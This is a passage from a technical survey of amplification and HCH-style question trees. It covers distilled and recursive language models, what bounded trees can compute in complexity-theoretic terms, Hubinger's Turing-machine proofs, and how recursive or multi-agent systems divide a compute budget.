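Accuracy followed the pattern of the error formula. In the shuffling problem, X first learned to repeat a shuffle two or three times, which H could do without help, and then 4–7, 8–15, 16–31 and 32–63 times. The amplified system was slightly less accurate at each level than X was at the level below, because each correct answer depended on several correct replies. X was less accurate than the amplified system it copied. With only five levels and two subquestions per split, the worst-case error is 31 times ε, so these problems are too shallow to show what happens after many rounds.

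*Training a tiny SupAmp model on easy tasks*, a small follow-up, used a small model and short training runs to study what happens when the overseer makes mistakes. It found that X could become more reliable than its overseer. One likely explanation is that the mistakes were partly random, so the right answer was still the most common one in the training data, and X filtered out much of the noise by learning the most common answer. Training can therefore recover some of the benefit of independent retries, though the model would also learn any mistake that the overseer made consistently. The report's author cautions that the experiments yielded few insights and that errors made some of the results useless.

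X does not have to follow the steps that H used. Christiano and colleagues see this as an advantage, since solving a problem as a whole can be much more efficient than solving it in pieces. But it makes supervision harder, because the small, checkable steps exist only while the system is producing training data. A supervisor can still test a sample of X's answers by having H work out the same questions with help from X, but this requires extra calls and can miss errors that X makes both when answering directly and when helping H.

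### Distilling recursive and multi-agent runs

Much of the recent work on recursive language models trains a model for the role H′ played in 2018. The model learns when to make subcalls and how to use the replies, but it still answers questions through a tree of subcalls. Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 1,000 example runs generated by the much larger Qwen3-Coder, with Qwen3-8B answering the subcalls. They reasoned that answering a subcall is much like any other reasoning task, so they concentrated on teaching the root model to write code and delegate. The gains that followed therefore do not show that a model can learn to produce the tree's answers without making the subcalls.

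*Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (2026) describes similar training with artificial examples. The model must solve a chain of tasks in which each correct answer unlocks the next ones. After solving its own task, it should pass the rest to a fresh copy instead of continuing alone. The recursion therefore forms a chain that gets one level deeper with each handover. The researchers trained two 27-billion-parameter models for 100 steps, with four examples per step.

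A model that learns single steps may be able to use them at depths not seen in training. In *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026), the model sees only its own subproblem and returns only its answer, much as H does at a node. A node at level 20 can therefore look just like a node at level 2, which is also why one stored action can serve for every list.

These models still make a tree of subcalls, so they still need the computation it requires and can still run forever. *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* defines a recursive model as having no output if any of its subcalls never returns, and its experiments rely on a finite number of iterations. A distilled model such as X avoids this problem because it makes no subcalls.

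Luo, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *AgentArk*, tried to remove the group of models altogether. They had five copies of one model debate a question over several rounds, with each copy reading what the others had written in the previous round. They then trained a single model on the results in three ways:

- The model learned from the reasoning that led to correct answers, together with the answers themselves.
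- The model learned from up to three different correct lines of reasoning for each question.
- A second model scored individual steps of reasoning, and the main model learned through reinforcement learning to produce steps with high scores.

Across 120 experiments, the trained model outperformed a single untrained model by 4.8 per cent on average and did slightly worse than the full debate. Scoring individual steps gave the most consistent gains, while adding more examples of reasoning did not reliably help. The average improvement was 4 to 6 per cent on the kinds of questions used in training, but only 1 to 3 per cent on other kinds. It was smallest on a set of medical questions, which depend heavily on specialist facts.

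In a pilot study, Luo and colleagues found that training on final answers alone led the model to fit particular tasks and generalize poorly. The 2018 method may have the same problem, since X learned only from questions and final answers. The evidence is indirect, though, because debaters read each other's reasoning, while the nodes of a question tree receive only replies to their own subquestions.

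Two features of the experiments make the gains hard to interpret. The trained models were mostly smaller than the models in the debate. A 600-million-parameter model that learns from five copies of a 32-billion-parameter model may improve because its teachers are larger, whether or not they debate. Luo and colleagues also used known correct answers to decide which reasoning to keep, which a developer distilling answers to questions that no person can solve would not have.

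## What a bounded tree can compute

Limits on a question tree make it stop, but they also restrict what it can work out. Researchers can compare these limits using complexity theory, which sorts problems by the time and memory they need. To do this, they replace the person with a simplified H, a deterministic procedure that always does the same thing with the same input. H finishes its step in polynomial time, meaning that if the original question has n characters, the step takes at most some fixed power of n operations, such as n² or n³. Replies from subcalls are assumed to arrive instantly.

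The limit is a power of the length of the original question, not of the question H receives. Otherwise each node could double the length of the question it passed on, and after 60 levels the question would be more than a quintillion times as long as the original.

### Four classes of problems

In complexity theory, a problem is an endless family of yes-or-no questions, such as "Is this number prime?" for every whole number. Four classes matter here:

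- P contains the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time.
- PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.
- EXP contains the problems that a computer can solve in exponential time, such as 2ⁿ steps.
- R contains every problem for which some program always halts with the right answer, with no limit on time or memory.

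Each class includes the ones listed before it. EXP is provably larger than P. Most researchers believe that PSPACE lies strictly between the two, but nobody has proved it.

The table shows how far a tree can reach under different limits. A "short" message is one of polynomial length.

| Limit on the tree | Problems it can solve |
|---|---|
| Polynomially many calls in total | P |
| Polynomial depth, short messages | PSPACE |
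| Exponential depth, short messages | EXP |
| Pointers and no limit | R |

The top row is the easiest to check. H alone can solve every problem in P, so the tree can too. If, for example, the budget allows n² calls and each takes n³ operations, the whole run takes n⁵ operations. An ordinary computer could also do this in polynomial time, so the tree can't solve any problem outside P.

A polynomial budget can still be useful. A tree of a million nodes can do a million times as much work as one H, which could be enough to answer a question that one H couldn't. Complexity classes don't reflect such factors because they describe only how the work grows as questions get longer.

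### A game of true and false

A tree with a depth limit can still have exponentially many nodes, which let it solve problems outside P if, as most researchers believe, PSPACE is larger than P. In *Computational Complexity*, a set of Oxford lecture slides, Goldberg (2022) describes a game in which two players, here called Ann and Bob, take turns setting the variables in a logical formula to true or false. Ann wants the formula to be true, and Bob wants it to be false. Deciding whether Ann can force a win is one of the hardest problems in PSPACE, because a computer can translate any other PSPACE problem into it in polynomial time.

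Suppose that Ann sets x, Bob sets y, Ann sets z, and the formula is:

```
(x or y) and (y or z) and (not y or not z)
```

H can solve the game by trying both values of the next variable:

```
Can Ann force a win?                 yes
    x true                           yes
        x true, y true               yes
            x true, y true, z true       no
            x true, y true, z false      yes
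        x true, y false              yes
            x true, y false, z true      yes
            x true, y false, z false     no
    x false                          no
        x false, y true              yes
            x false, y true, z true      no
            x false, y true, z false     yes
        x false, y false             no
            x false, y false, z true     no
            x false, y false, z false    no
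```

At the bottom of the tree, H checks whether the chosen values make the formula true. Higher up, if Ann moves next, H answers "yes" when at least one reply is "yes", and if Bob moves next, H answers "yes" only when both replies are "yes". A game with n variables has a tree of depth n, and each message contains only the formula and the values chosen so far. A tree with polynomial depth and short messages can therefore solve every problem in PSPACE.

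Such a tree can't solve problems outside PSPACE, because a computer can work through it one branch at a time. After finishing a branch, the computer keeps only the reply, so it stores just the nodes on one path down from the top. With 60 variables the tree has about 2.3 quintillion nodes, but at most 61 are open at once. This holds however H combines the replies, provided her step takes polynomial time.

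### Alternating machines

In *Alternation* (1981), Chandra, Kozen and Stockmeyer studied alternating machines, which are imaginary computers that split in the same way. An alternating machine can split into several copies at any step. At some steps the parent accepts if at least one copy accepts, like H on Ann's turn, and at others only if all of them do, like H on Bob's turn. The copies run in parallel and communicate only with their parent and their own offspring.

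Two of their theorems match the middle rows of the table:

```
alternating polynomial time  = PSPACE
alternating polynomial space = EXP
```

Time on an alternating machine is the length of a path through the tree, so it corresponds to depth. Space is how much one copy can store, so it corresponds to message length. With short messages, polynomial depth therefore gives PSPACE, and removing the depth limit raises this to EXP.

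Chandra and colleagues also handle branches that never end. They give an unfinished branch a third value, "incomplete", and let a parent reply as soon as the finished branches settle its answer. For example, a parent that needs every copy to accept can reject as soon as one rejects. In the least fixed point of HCH, by contrast, one endless subcall blocks the node above it. Replying early is safe in their model because no later reply can change the parent's answer, but an H who combines replies in some other way may need all of them.

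### Why short messages stop at EXP

H can do more with her replies than an alternating machine can, but she is still within EXP if messages are short. This can be proved with a table of answers. Let N be the number of possible questions, which is exponential when messages are short. A computer starts with a table of N blank entries, one for each question. In each round, it runs H on every question, using the entries it already has, and fills in an answer whenever H gets all the replies she asks for. It stops after a round that adds nothing. Every earlier round fills in at least one entry, so there are at most N + 1 rounds of at most N runs each, which is still an exponential amount of work. *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* uses a similar table to prove its upper bound.

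Any entry still blank at the end belongs to a question whose tree never halts. Short messages therefore let us distinguish an endless run from a long one, though this may take exponential time. They also make a depth limit of N harmless, because a chain with more than N nodes must repeat a question, and a deterministic H who sees only her question will then repeat the same loop forever.

### Running a machine one step per call

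*Alignment proposals and complexity classes* (Hubinger, 2020) compares HCH with several other ways to supervise AI. Hubinger counts a proposal as reaching a complexity class if, for every problem in the class, H has a polynomial-time strategy that would make any optimal model M answer correctly. For amplification, M is optimal if it satisfies the fixed-point equation exactly.

His proof for weak HCH uses a Turing machine, the standard simple model of a computer. It has a row of cells called the tape, a head that reads and writes one cell at a time, and a fixed set of internal states. Given a machine that solves some PSPACE problem, H follows these rules:

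1. For the original problem, ask what the machine will answer from its starting position, and relay the reply.
2. For any later position, work out the machine's next step. If the machine then accepts or rejects, report that.
3. If it has not finished, ask the same question about the new position and relay the reply.

For example, a machine can check whether a string has an even number of ones by switching between two states, "even" and "odd", each time it reads a one. For the string 101, the chain is:

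```
State even, head on the first symbol
    State odd, head on the second symbol
        State odd, head on the third symbol
            State even, head past the end  →  accept
```

The last H gets the right answer from the machine's rules, and every H above relays it. Each message has to contain the whole tape, which is possible because a machine for a PSPACE problem uses only polynomially many cells.

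The chain never branches but can be exponentially deep, while the tree for Ann and Bob's game is shallow and exponentially wide. The nodes in the chain only relay, so they don't need to store anything while they wait. This is why the two-level model described under depth limits can do the same work without a deep chain. The chain also has no counter, so it ends only because the machine halts.

### Asking about one cell at one moment

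A machine that runs for exponential time can fill exponentially many cells, which would not fit in a short message. A commenter on Hubinger's post sketched a solution in which H asks about one cell at one moment. Hubinger replied that he was already preparing a similar proof, and he published it in July 2020. It uses two kinds of question:

- (i) asks for the machine's state after i steps and the symbol under its head.
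- (i, j) asks for the symbol j cells to the right of the head after i steps. A negative j means cells to the left.

H answers them as follows:

1. For the original problem, she calculates a number of steps t by which the machine must have finished, and asks (t). A machine that finishes early stays in its final state, so the reply gives the result.
2. For (i), she asks (i − 1), (i − 1, −1) and (i − 1, 1). These give her the old state and the symbols under and beside the head, from which she can work out the new state and the symbol now under the head.
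3. For (i, j), she asks (i − 1) to find out what the machine wrote and which way it moved. If it wrote in the cell she was asked about, she returns the new symbol. Otherwise she asks for that cell's contents one step earlier, adjusting j for the head's movement.
4. When i is 0, she reads the answer from the starting tape.

Hubinger's text has a small error in rule 3, where H returns the symbol that was in the cell before the machine wrote there. The proof works if H returns the new symbol instead.

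These questions stay short because large numbers don't take many digits. H can ask about step one quintillion with a 19-digit number, and she never handles more than a few symbols of the tape.

The number i is a depth counter. Every subquestion has a smaller i, so every chain of subquestions ends. The counter reaches zero exactly where H knows the answer, whereas an ordinary depth limit can force her to guess. The top node must calculate t in advance, which is possible for every problem in EXP, but a problem in R may have no time limit that H could calculate or write down.

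### How many calls this takes

Without memoization, the tree for this proof is enormous. Let a(i) be the largest possible number of nodes in the tree for (i), and b(i) the largest number for (i, j). Then a(0) and b(0) are both 1, and:

```
a(i) = 1 + a(i-1) + 2b(i-1)
b(i) = 1 + a(i-1) + b(i-1)
```

Each extra step multiplies the size of the tree by about 2.41, but many of the questions are the same. Going back one step changes j by at most one, so there are at most 2k + 1 different questions about the moment k steps before the end. Over i steps, this adds up to at most (i + 1)² different questions.

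| Steps of the machine | Most nodes without memoization | Most different questions |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 13,859 | 121 |
| 20 | about 93 million | 441 |
| 60 | about 2 × 10²³ | 3,721 |
| 1,024 | about 10³⁹² | 1,050,625 |

If the machine runs for 2ⁿ steps, there are about 4ⁿ different questions, which is exponential in n. The tree has about 2.41 raised to the power 2ⁿ nodes, which is doubly exponential. *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* has a similar proof with separate questions for the machine's state, the position of its head and the contents of each cell. In that proof, the number of calls can grow fourfold with each step. Storing the answers would reduce the work to exponential, but the paper's basic model cannot store them.

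Unless PSPACE and EXP are the same class, some problems in EXP need a tree with more than exponentially many nodes when messages are short, however the questions are split. Suppose that a tree with short messages has only exponentially many nodes, and that Ann and Bob disagree about its answer. Ann picks a node that divides the tree into two parts, neither of them tiny, and states that node's answer. Bob must then challenge either her answer for that node or her claim that the top answer follows from it. They repeat this on the part that Bob challenges. After polynomially many rounds, only one node is left, and a single run of H shows who is right. A tree of polynomial depth can decide who wins this game, so the original problem is in PSPACE.

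With an exponential amount of work, then, memoization makes the difference between PSPACE and EXP.

### Pointers

To show that strong HCH reaches R, Hubinger changes how the chain stores the tape. Two linked lists start at the head, one for each direction, and each item contains one symbol and a pointer to the rest of the list. H can read the symbol under the head, carry out one step and pass on updated pointers without reading the rest of the tape. Her work at each node stays the same however long the tape grows, so the chain can run any machine that halts.

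If H is an ordinary program and the tree always ends, the tree can't solve a problem outside R, because a computer could run the tree. If H starts a machine that never halts, the chain never ends either.

### If nobody can build the optimal model

These proofs assume an optimal model, however much computation it would need. One commenter on Hubinger's post argued that this undermines the case for safety:

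1. In practice, nobody can build a machine that solves problems outside P.
2. An optimal model trained by HCH or a similar proposal would solve problems outside P.
3. So nobody can build the optimal model.
4. Existing arguments that these proposals are safe are about the optimal model, so they would not show that a real one is safe.

The commenter pointed out that this assumes PSPACE is larger than P. Hubinger's later proof makes the assumption unnecessary, because EXP is known to be larger than P.

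Another commenter replied that the proofs are an analogy in which P stands for whatever H can solve. The opening premise would then be that nobody can build a machine that solves problems H can't, which is much harder to believe. The critic had read the proofs literally and thought it plausible that AI could give people at most a polynomial speed-up. The defender answered that real models will not be optimal, but that knowing what an optimal one would do is still useful. He compared this with reinforcement learning algorithms, which he trusts more when somebody has proved they would work under ideal conditions.

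Hubinger agreed that arguments about an optimal model may not apply to real ones. He did not think this was necessarily bad for the proposals, but said they would need guarantees that also hold for models that are not optimal.

His own chain shows how hard such guarantees may be to get. Suppose M satisfies the fixed-point equation at every link except one, where it changes "accept" to "reject". Every node above that link relays the wrong answer, so M is wrong about all of those questions, including the original one. In a chain of a quintillion links, training on randomly sampled questions would almost certainly never find the fault.

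### People with fixed limits

A person's limits don't grow with the length of the question. A commenter on Hubinger's post said he can solve any logic puzzle of a certain kind if it has fewer than ten conditions, even though the general problem is probably outside P. He also said he can't multiply a trillion numbers together, which is a problem in P.

A problem can also belong to a complexity class without anyone knowing how to solve it. Another commenter imagined a program that ignores its input and prints a proof of Fermat's last theorem. It runs in constant time if the proof is already in the code, but that doesn't help anyone find the proof. Hubinger's proofs have the same limitation. H needs the rules of a machine that already solves the problem, and nobody has such a machine for "Is this plan safe?"

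If a person has only 15 minutes, the distinctions between the complexity classes no longer apply, because the person can read only finitely many different questions. For example, if messages can contain at most 1,000 characters from an alphabet of 30, there are about 10¹⁴⁷⁷ possible questions of full length. That is far too many to answer in practice, but in theory a finite list of answers puts any problem limited to these questions in P.

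Pointers help more here than they do for the idealized H. If the problem statement is also behind a pointer, each step of Hubinger's chain takes the same small amount of work no matter how long the problem or the tape is. A person could do one step in 15 minutes, and enough people could run any program. But they would be acting as parts of a computer, and the result would not depend on their judgement.

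For this reason, the commenter who defended the proofs as an analogy found them less convincing than an earlier proof about debate. He doesn't expect any of these proposals to work by simulating Turing machines. The debate proof relies on two players narrowing their disagreement, which is closer to how debate is meant to encourage honesty.

### Recursion and context length

A language model also has a limit on how much text it can process at once, called its context length. *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* examines what a model can compute if no call's context may exceed S tokens, where S is at least the length of the input. Calls that are waiting for a reply can be stored elsewhere and don't count towards S.

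| Recursion | Problems a model can solve with context length S | If S is polynomial |
|---|---|---|
| None | All that need up to about S steps, and none that need more than about S² | P |
| Constant depth | Those that need up to about S memory | PSPACE |
| Unlimited depth | Those that need up to exponentially many steps in S | EXP |

Constant depth is enough for PSPACE in this model because the upper level can make exponentially many calls in a row, which an H limited to polynomial time could not do.

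Recursion can greatly reduce the context a problem needs. Ignoring constant factors, a problem that takes a quintillion steps would need at least a billion tokens of context without recursion. With recursion, each call needs room for the input and a small multiple of 60 tokens, because 60 binary digits are enough to count the steps.

Shallow recursion has no such advantage over the simpler method of having a model regularly replace its notes with a summary, which can also solve any problem that needs about S memory. The paper proves that no method confined to a single context can do better. It also proves that more elaborate software around the model, such as a system of specialized agents, can't beat plain recursion at the same depth and context length, as long as the tools it uses aren't too powerful.

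The theorem concerns context and doesn't show that recursion saves time or reduces cost. The depth may have to be exponential, and without memoization the number of calls may be doubly exponential. Recursion also doesn't reduce what a call must read. If an answer is somewhere in a long text, the call still needs a way to find it, such as using code to search the stored text, as in Recursive Language Models.

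### Tests on logic puzzles and small Go boards

The paper that presents the theorem also describes training models to use recursion. One test was SAT, the problem of deciding whether any choice of true and false values satisfies a list of conditions. This is the formula game with a single player who sets every variable. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, on worked examples of a standard search method. Each call receives the conditions and the values chosen so far. The model replies "yes" or "no" if it can, and otherwise sets one more variable and calls itself. If that call returns "no", it tries the opposite value.

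Training used puzzles with up to 30 conditions, and the hard test puzzles had 31 to 50. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, where guessing would score 50.

| Model | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recursive model | 98 | 95 | 64 |
| Qwen3-235B | 88.0 | 64.8 | 51.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.1 | 58.1 | 52.9 |
| GPT-4o | 69.9 | 55.2 | 48.8 |

The much larger models had only ordinary prompts and weren't trained on the search method, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of recursion from that of training. The score on hard puzzles is better than guessing, but the search is still far from reliable. That score comes from 100 puzzles and has a margin of error of about nine points.

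The other test, which is better controlled, is to determine whether the player to move can force a win in Go on a 4 × 4 board. An exact program solved each position and recorded its search, and the researchers trained a model of 3.2 million parameters from scratch on these records in three formats. The full transcript keeps the whole search in context. PENCIL, an earlier method, uses one context but erases finished parts of the search and keeps only their results. The recursive format gives each position its own call.

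| Format | Exact record, familiar lengths | Exact record, longer searches | Right answer with a valid search | Most tokens in view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full transcript | 73.4% | 1.0% | 81.6% | 16,356 |
| PENCIL | 71.0% | 5.6% | 90.6% | 595 |
| Recursive | 91.8% | 38.5% | 96.9% | 54 |

The model had to predict every token of the search correctly for the two "exact record" columns, but it always saw the correct earlier text. These scores therefore don't show what happens when a model has to build on its own mistakes. The column for valid searches shows this because the model worked from its own output, but it covers only 256 positions of familiar lengths. All three formats scored above 96 per cent on the final answer alone, which suggests that the model can often guess the winner without a sound search.

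The longer searches averaged 316 calls in the recursive format, compared with 35 in training. If mistakes were independent, a score of 38.5 per cent would mean the model got about 99.7 per cent of calls exactly right. That is a high rate for a tiny model, but most of the long searches still contained an error.

Recursion did not reduce the total amount of text. The longer searches averaged 9,876 tokens in the recursive format and 6,956 as full transcripts.

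## How to divide a budget, and whether a model can learn to

The complexity results assume that H splits questions well and can make every call she needs. When a tree runs on a fixed compute budget, H also has to decide how many units each subquestion gets. She could calculate the best division if she knew how much each extra unit would help, but she rarely knows this, and finding out uses part of the budget.

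### When H knows what each unit will buy

Suppose that H has 100 units for two subquestions, one easy and one hard. If she spends t units on a subquestion, her chance of solving it is:

```
easy:  1 - e^(-t/10)
hard:  1 - e^(-t/40)
```

The easy subquestion has a 63 per cent chance of being solved with 10 units of budget, while the hard one needs 40 units for the same chance. For both, each extra unit raises the chance by less than the one before.

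An even split gives 50 units to each. H then solves the easy subquestion 99.3 per cent of the time and the hard one 71.3 per cent of the time, or 1.71 subquestions on average. But the last unit she spent on the easy subquestion added only about 0.07 percentage points, while the last one on the hard subquestion added about 0.7. She should keep moving units to the hard subquestion until the last unit buys the same on both. If a is the easy share and b the hard share:

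```
(1/10) · e^(-a/10) = (1/40) · e^(-b/40)      with a + b = 100
a = 8 · (2.5 + ln 4) = 31.1                  b = 68.9
```

The chances are now 95.5 and 82.1 per cent, or 1.78 subquestions on average. The last unit on either side adds about 0.45 percentage points.

The same rule works for any number of subquestions. H can set a threshold of 0.45 points and give each subquestion more units for as long as the next unit adds more than that, without comparing the subquestions with one another. If units are left over at the end, the threshold was too high, and if she runs out early, it was too low.

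The best division also depends on what H needs. So far she has wanted as many answers as possible. If one answer is useless without the other, she should maximize the chance of getting both, so the last unit of budget spent on each subquestion should raise the chance of answering it by the same proportion. The table gives the best shares for each goal, with the easy subquestion first.

| Budget | As many answers as possible | Both answers |
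|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 and 0 | 4.6 and 5.4 |
| 20 | 15.1 and 4.9 | 8.5 and 11.5 |
| 50 | 21.1 and 28.9 | 17.8 and 32.2 |
| 100 | 31.1 and 68.9 | 30.0 and 70.0 |

With 100 units, H should divide the budget almost the same way whether she wants as many answers as possible or needs both. She then gets both answers 78.5 per cent of the time, compared with 70.9 per cent for an even split. With only ten units, the best division depends on her goal. To get as many answers as possible, she should spend all ten on the easy subquestion, because the first unit spent on the hard one would add less than the tenth spent on the easy one. She has to split the units almost evenly if she needs both answers, and even then she will succeed only about 5 per cent of the time.

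The rule can fail if returns do not diminish steadily. Suppose H has 100 units to divide between two subquestions, and each yields nothing until H has spent 60 units on it, then a full answer. An even split satisfies the rule, since the last unit spent on each subquestion adds nothing, but it solves neither. H should give 60 units to one and abandon the other.

### Performance profiles

A performance profile is a curve of answer quality against computing time. *Composing Real-Time Systems* (Russell and Zilberstein, 1991) studies how to build a large program out of parts that give better answers when they have more time. The tutorial *Resource-bounded and Time-critical Reasoning* (Greenwald and Zilberstein, 2003) presents such composition as one part of controlling computation from a higher level, alongside predicting performance and scheduling deliberation.

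Some parts must be given their time limit in advance, like a subcall that plans its work around a fixed grant. Others can stop at any moment and return their best answer so far. Russell and Zilberstein showed how to turn the first kind into the second. The software runs the part with 1 unit, then 2, then 4, then 8, and keeps the latest finished answer. If someone stops it just before the 8-unit run ends, it has used almost 15 units and returns the answer from the 4-unit run. To reach the same answer, this method never needs more than four times as many units as a run given its limit from the start. A tree could use it when the node above might withdraw the rest of a grant.

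Profiles also make it possible to divide a budget across a whole tree without considering every division. Starting at the bottom, the software works out each node's best result for every budget from 0 to 100 units and stores the results in a table, which is the node's profile. The software can work out the profile of the node above from these tables alone, because it doesn't matter how the nodes below produce their results.

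If results add up, as in the example with two subquestions, combining two tables takes 5,151 comparisons. The 12-node multiplication tree has 11 links, so dividing 100 units among its nodes takes 56,661 comparisons, whereas there are about 470 trillion possible divisions.

Optimizing each branch separately works only if a better reply never makes the answer above it worse. Otherwise, the best result for a branch might not be the best one for the tree. In *Optimal composition of real-time systems*, Zilberstein and Russell (1996) prove that optimizing one piece of a program at a time gives the best overall division for a large class of programs.

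The method fails when subquestions share a subproblem. Suppose that two subquestions, A and B, both depend on C, and that the software memoizes C's answer. A's table might be based on giving C 10 units, and B's on giving it 30. These allocations conflict, and adding the two tables would count C's budget twice. The software could fix C's share, optimize everything else, and repeat this for every possible share, but with five shared subquestions and 100 possible shares for each, that would take ten billion rounds.

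Zilberstein and Russell prove that the general problem is NP-complete, so no known method is always fast. Memoization saves calls, but it turns the tree into a network, which makes the best division of the budget harder to find.

### When H has to find out

Nobody has a performance profile for "What are the biggest risks of this plan?" H can partly make up for this if she can tell when a subquestion is solved. In the example with 100 units, suppose she gives the whole budget to the easy subquestion and, once it has an answer, uses whatever is left on the hard one. She solves 1.89 subquestions on average, which beats the best fixed division. If she doesn't know which subquestion is easy and picks the order at random, she still averages 1.85, so recognizing a finished answer helps more here than knowing the performance profiles. The advantage shrinks if a subcall stops early with a wrong answer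 that looks right.

H can't pass on unused units in this way when subcalls run in parallel, so she may want to find out more before she sets their shares. Suppose she knows one subquestion is easy and the other hard, but not which is which. The best she can do is split the budget evenly, with an average of 1.71. If she uses 5 units on a test that tells her which is which, she can divide the remaining 95 accordingly and average 1.75. Testing first is better than splitting evenly as long as the test uses no more than 13 units.

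Ought proposes that H should often ask about the method before asking about the problem. Her first subquestion would be "What approach should we take to problem #1?", and her second would ask for the result of applying that approach. Ought thinks a system of this kind can't compete with other ways of solving hard problems if each H just picks the split that occurs to her. A larger budget for the question about the approach could completely change how the tree works on the problem. If the question is whether a plan is safe, the tree might search for how similar plans have failed instead of listing obvious worries.

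But H then has to decide how much of her budget to spend on choosing an approach. She could ask that as a subquestion too, as Ought notes, and then ask how to approach the question about approaches. A budget guarantees that this will stop, but perhaps only once the whole budget is gone. Even one layer of such questions uses up much of the budget if every node asks them. If each node spends half its grant on choosing an approach and passes on the rest, a grant of 100 units shrinks to 12.5 after three levels.

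Russell and Wefald (1991), in *Principles of metareasoning*, give a rule for when to stop. They treat a computation as an action whose benefit is that it may lead to a better choice:

```
value of a computation =   expected value of H's choice afterwards
                         - value of the choice she would make now
                         - cost of the computation
```

H should run the computation with the highest value, and act as soon as no computation has a value above zero.

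Suppose that approach A works 60 per cent of the time. Approach B works either 30 or 80 per cent of the time, and H thinks these equally likely. On average B works 55 per cent of the time, so without checking she would choose A. If she checks B first, half the time she will find that it works 80 per cent of the time and switch, and otherwise she will stay with A. Her average chance of success rises to 70 per cent, a gain of ten points. If a unit of budget spent elsewhere in the tree would add half a point, the check is worth up to 20 units.

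If B's possible rates were 30 and 55 per cent, H would choose A either way, so spending budget on the check would gain her nothing, however unsure she was about B's rate.

The rule ends the regress only if H can estimate these values with little computation, for example from how similar checks turned out before, and does not deliberate about the estimates. In the simplest version, H also values each computation separately, which can make H stop too soon. Suppose that B works only if two conditions both hold, and that each has an independent 50 per cent chance of holding. If H checks one condition and finds that it holds, B's chance of working is still only 50 per cent, below A's 60 per cent. H would choose A anyway, so neither check is worth doing alone. If H checks both, there is a 25 per cent chance that both hold and H can switch to B, which raises the overall chance of success from 60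 to 70 per cent.

### Showing a model what it has left

A language model can make a rough version of this judgement without special training if its instructions ask for it and it is told how much budget remains. In *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested whether giving agents this information helps. Their agents answered questions by searching the web and opening pages, with a separate limit on calls to each tool. A small add-on called Budget Tracker gave the agent advice at the start on how to behave when the budget was high or low. After each tool call, it showed the agent how many calls it had used and how many remained.

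The table shows results for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro model on BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions whose answers are hard to find online.

| Agent | Cap on each tool | Correct answers | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10 | 10.3% | 5.2 cents |
| Ordinary | 30 | 10.5% | 8.0 cents |
| Ordinary | 100 | 12.6% | 9.9 cents |
| With Budget Tracker | 10 | 12.8% | 6.8 cents |

The ordinary agent made poor use of a higher search cap. With 100 searches available, it made about 14 and stopped, because it either thought it had the answer or was stuck. At a cap of 10, Budget Tracker raised accuracy by 2.5 points but also increased spending by 31 per cent. A better comparison is with the ordinary agent at a cap of 30, which cost more than Budget Tracker at 10 and got fewer answers right. The difference in accuracy is only about two points, though, and results at a cap of 100 varied by around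 one point between runs.

Liu and colleagues then added planning and checking in a larger system called BATS. The model keeps a tree of steps and adjusts the breadth of its search to suit the remaining budget. When it proposes an answer, a checking step compares the answer with each clue in the question. The system then accepts the answer, continues that line of search or abandons it. With a cap of 100 calls to each tool, BATS got 24.6 per cent of the BrowseComp questions right.

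Some of that gain came from using more of the budget. When the system stopped at the first answer that passed its check, accuracy was 18.7 per cent, and without the planning and checking steps it was 14.6. But Liu and colleagues also compared BATS with a fixed rule that ran the ordinary agent repeatedly and took the most common answer. On 200 BrowseComp questions, BATS was more accurate at similar or lower total cost, counting tokens and tools. A flexible division beat a fixed rule in this comparison, although the flexibility came from instructions, not training.

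These agents worked alone. Dahal, Bakhtin and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Before Thinking*, tested something closer to a question tree. A controller gives tasks to workers, each of which sees only the original problem, its own instructions and the earlier results that the controller selects. In each cycle, the controller goes through four stages:

1. It updates a short summary of what the run has found.
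2. It proposes possible next tasks without seeing the remaining budget, so that it does not overlook expensive ideas.
3. It weighs those tasks against the remaining budget.
4. It writes instructions for the chosen task, or stops and submits an earlier result.

The third stage is a prompted estimate of the value of computation. The controller's own calls come out of the same budget as the workers' calls, so deliberation is worthwhile only if it helps more than the worker calls it displaces. For comparison, Dahal and colleagues ran the same workers with a simpler controller that chose each action in a single call after reading the full history of the run.

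At the largest budgets, the four-stage controller scored higher in all 12 comparisons, which covered three models and four benchmarks. The average gain on each benchmark was between 3.6 and 4.2 points. On ProgramBench, where a system must rebuild a program from its documentation and a copy that it can run but not read, the budget affected the result:

| Model | Maximum calls | Simple controller | Four-stage controller |
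|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 400 | 62.7 | 56.6 |
| Opus 4.8 | 1,200 | 65.3 | 67.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1,200 | 63.7 | 71.5 |

Deliberation lowered Opus 4.8's score with a limit of 400 calls and raised it with 1,200, but the two controllers did not use the same number of calls at the higher limit. With GPT-5.5, the simple controller stopped after using about 18 per cent of its allowance, or roughly 216 calls. The four-stage controller used between 89 and 101 per cent across the three models. With GPT-5.5 and a limit of 400 calls, the four-stage controller scored 64.1, about the same as the simple controller at any limit. Much of its advantage therefore seems to come from making good use of extra calls rather than getting more out of the same number.

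Dahal and colleagues also gave a modified version of Zhang and colleagues' recursive system a budget of 100 calls. It scored below the simple controller in all nine comparisons, so the ability to make nested calls was not enough for it to use the budget well.

Knowing when to stop depends on recognizing a right answer, and workers were sometimes bad at this. Dahal and colleagues took pairs of answers, one right and one wrong, and measured how often the right one was rated higher. On a set of difficult proofs with Gemini 3.1 Pro, the workers' confidence in their own answers was higher for the right one 55 per cent of the time (chance is 50), while the controller's ratings were higher for the right one 88 per cent of the time. Relying on the workers' confidence would often mean taking back a grant too early or too late. The gap between the two kinds of rating was much smaller for GPT-5.5 and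 Opus 4.8.

### What to reward

By training on many problems, a model can learn which ways of dividing a budget tend to succeed, so it doesn't have to work out the value of each computation during a run. The usual method is reinforcement learning, in which software scores each attempt and makes the choices behind high-scoring attempts more likely.

A simple score gives one point for a right answer and subtracts a charge for each unit:

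```
reward = (1 if the answer is right, otherwise 0) - c · units used
```

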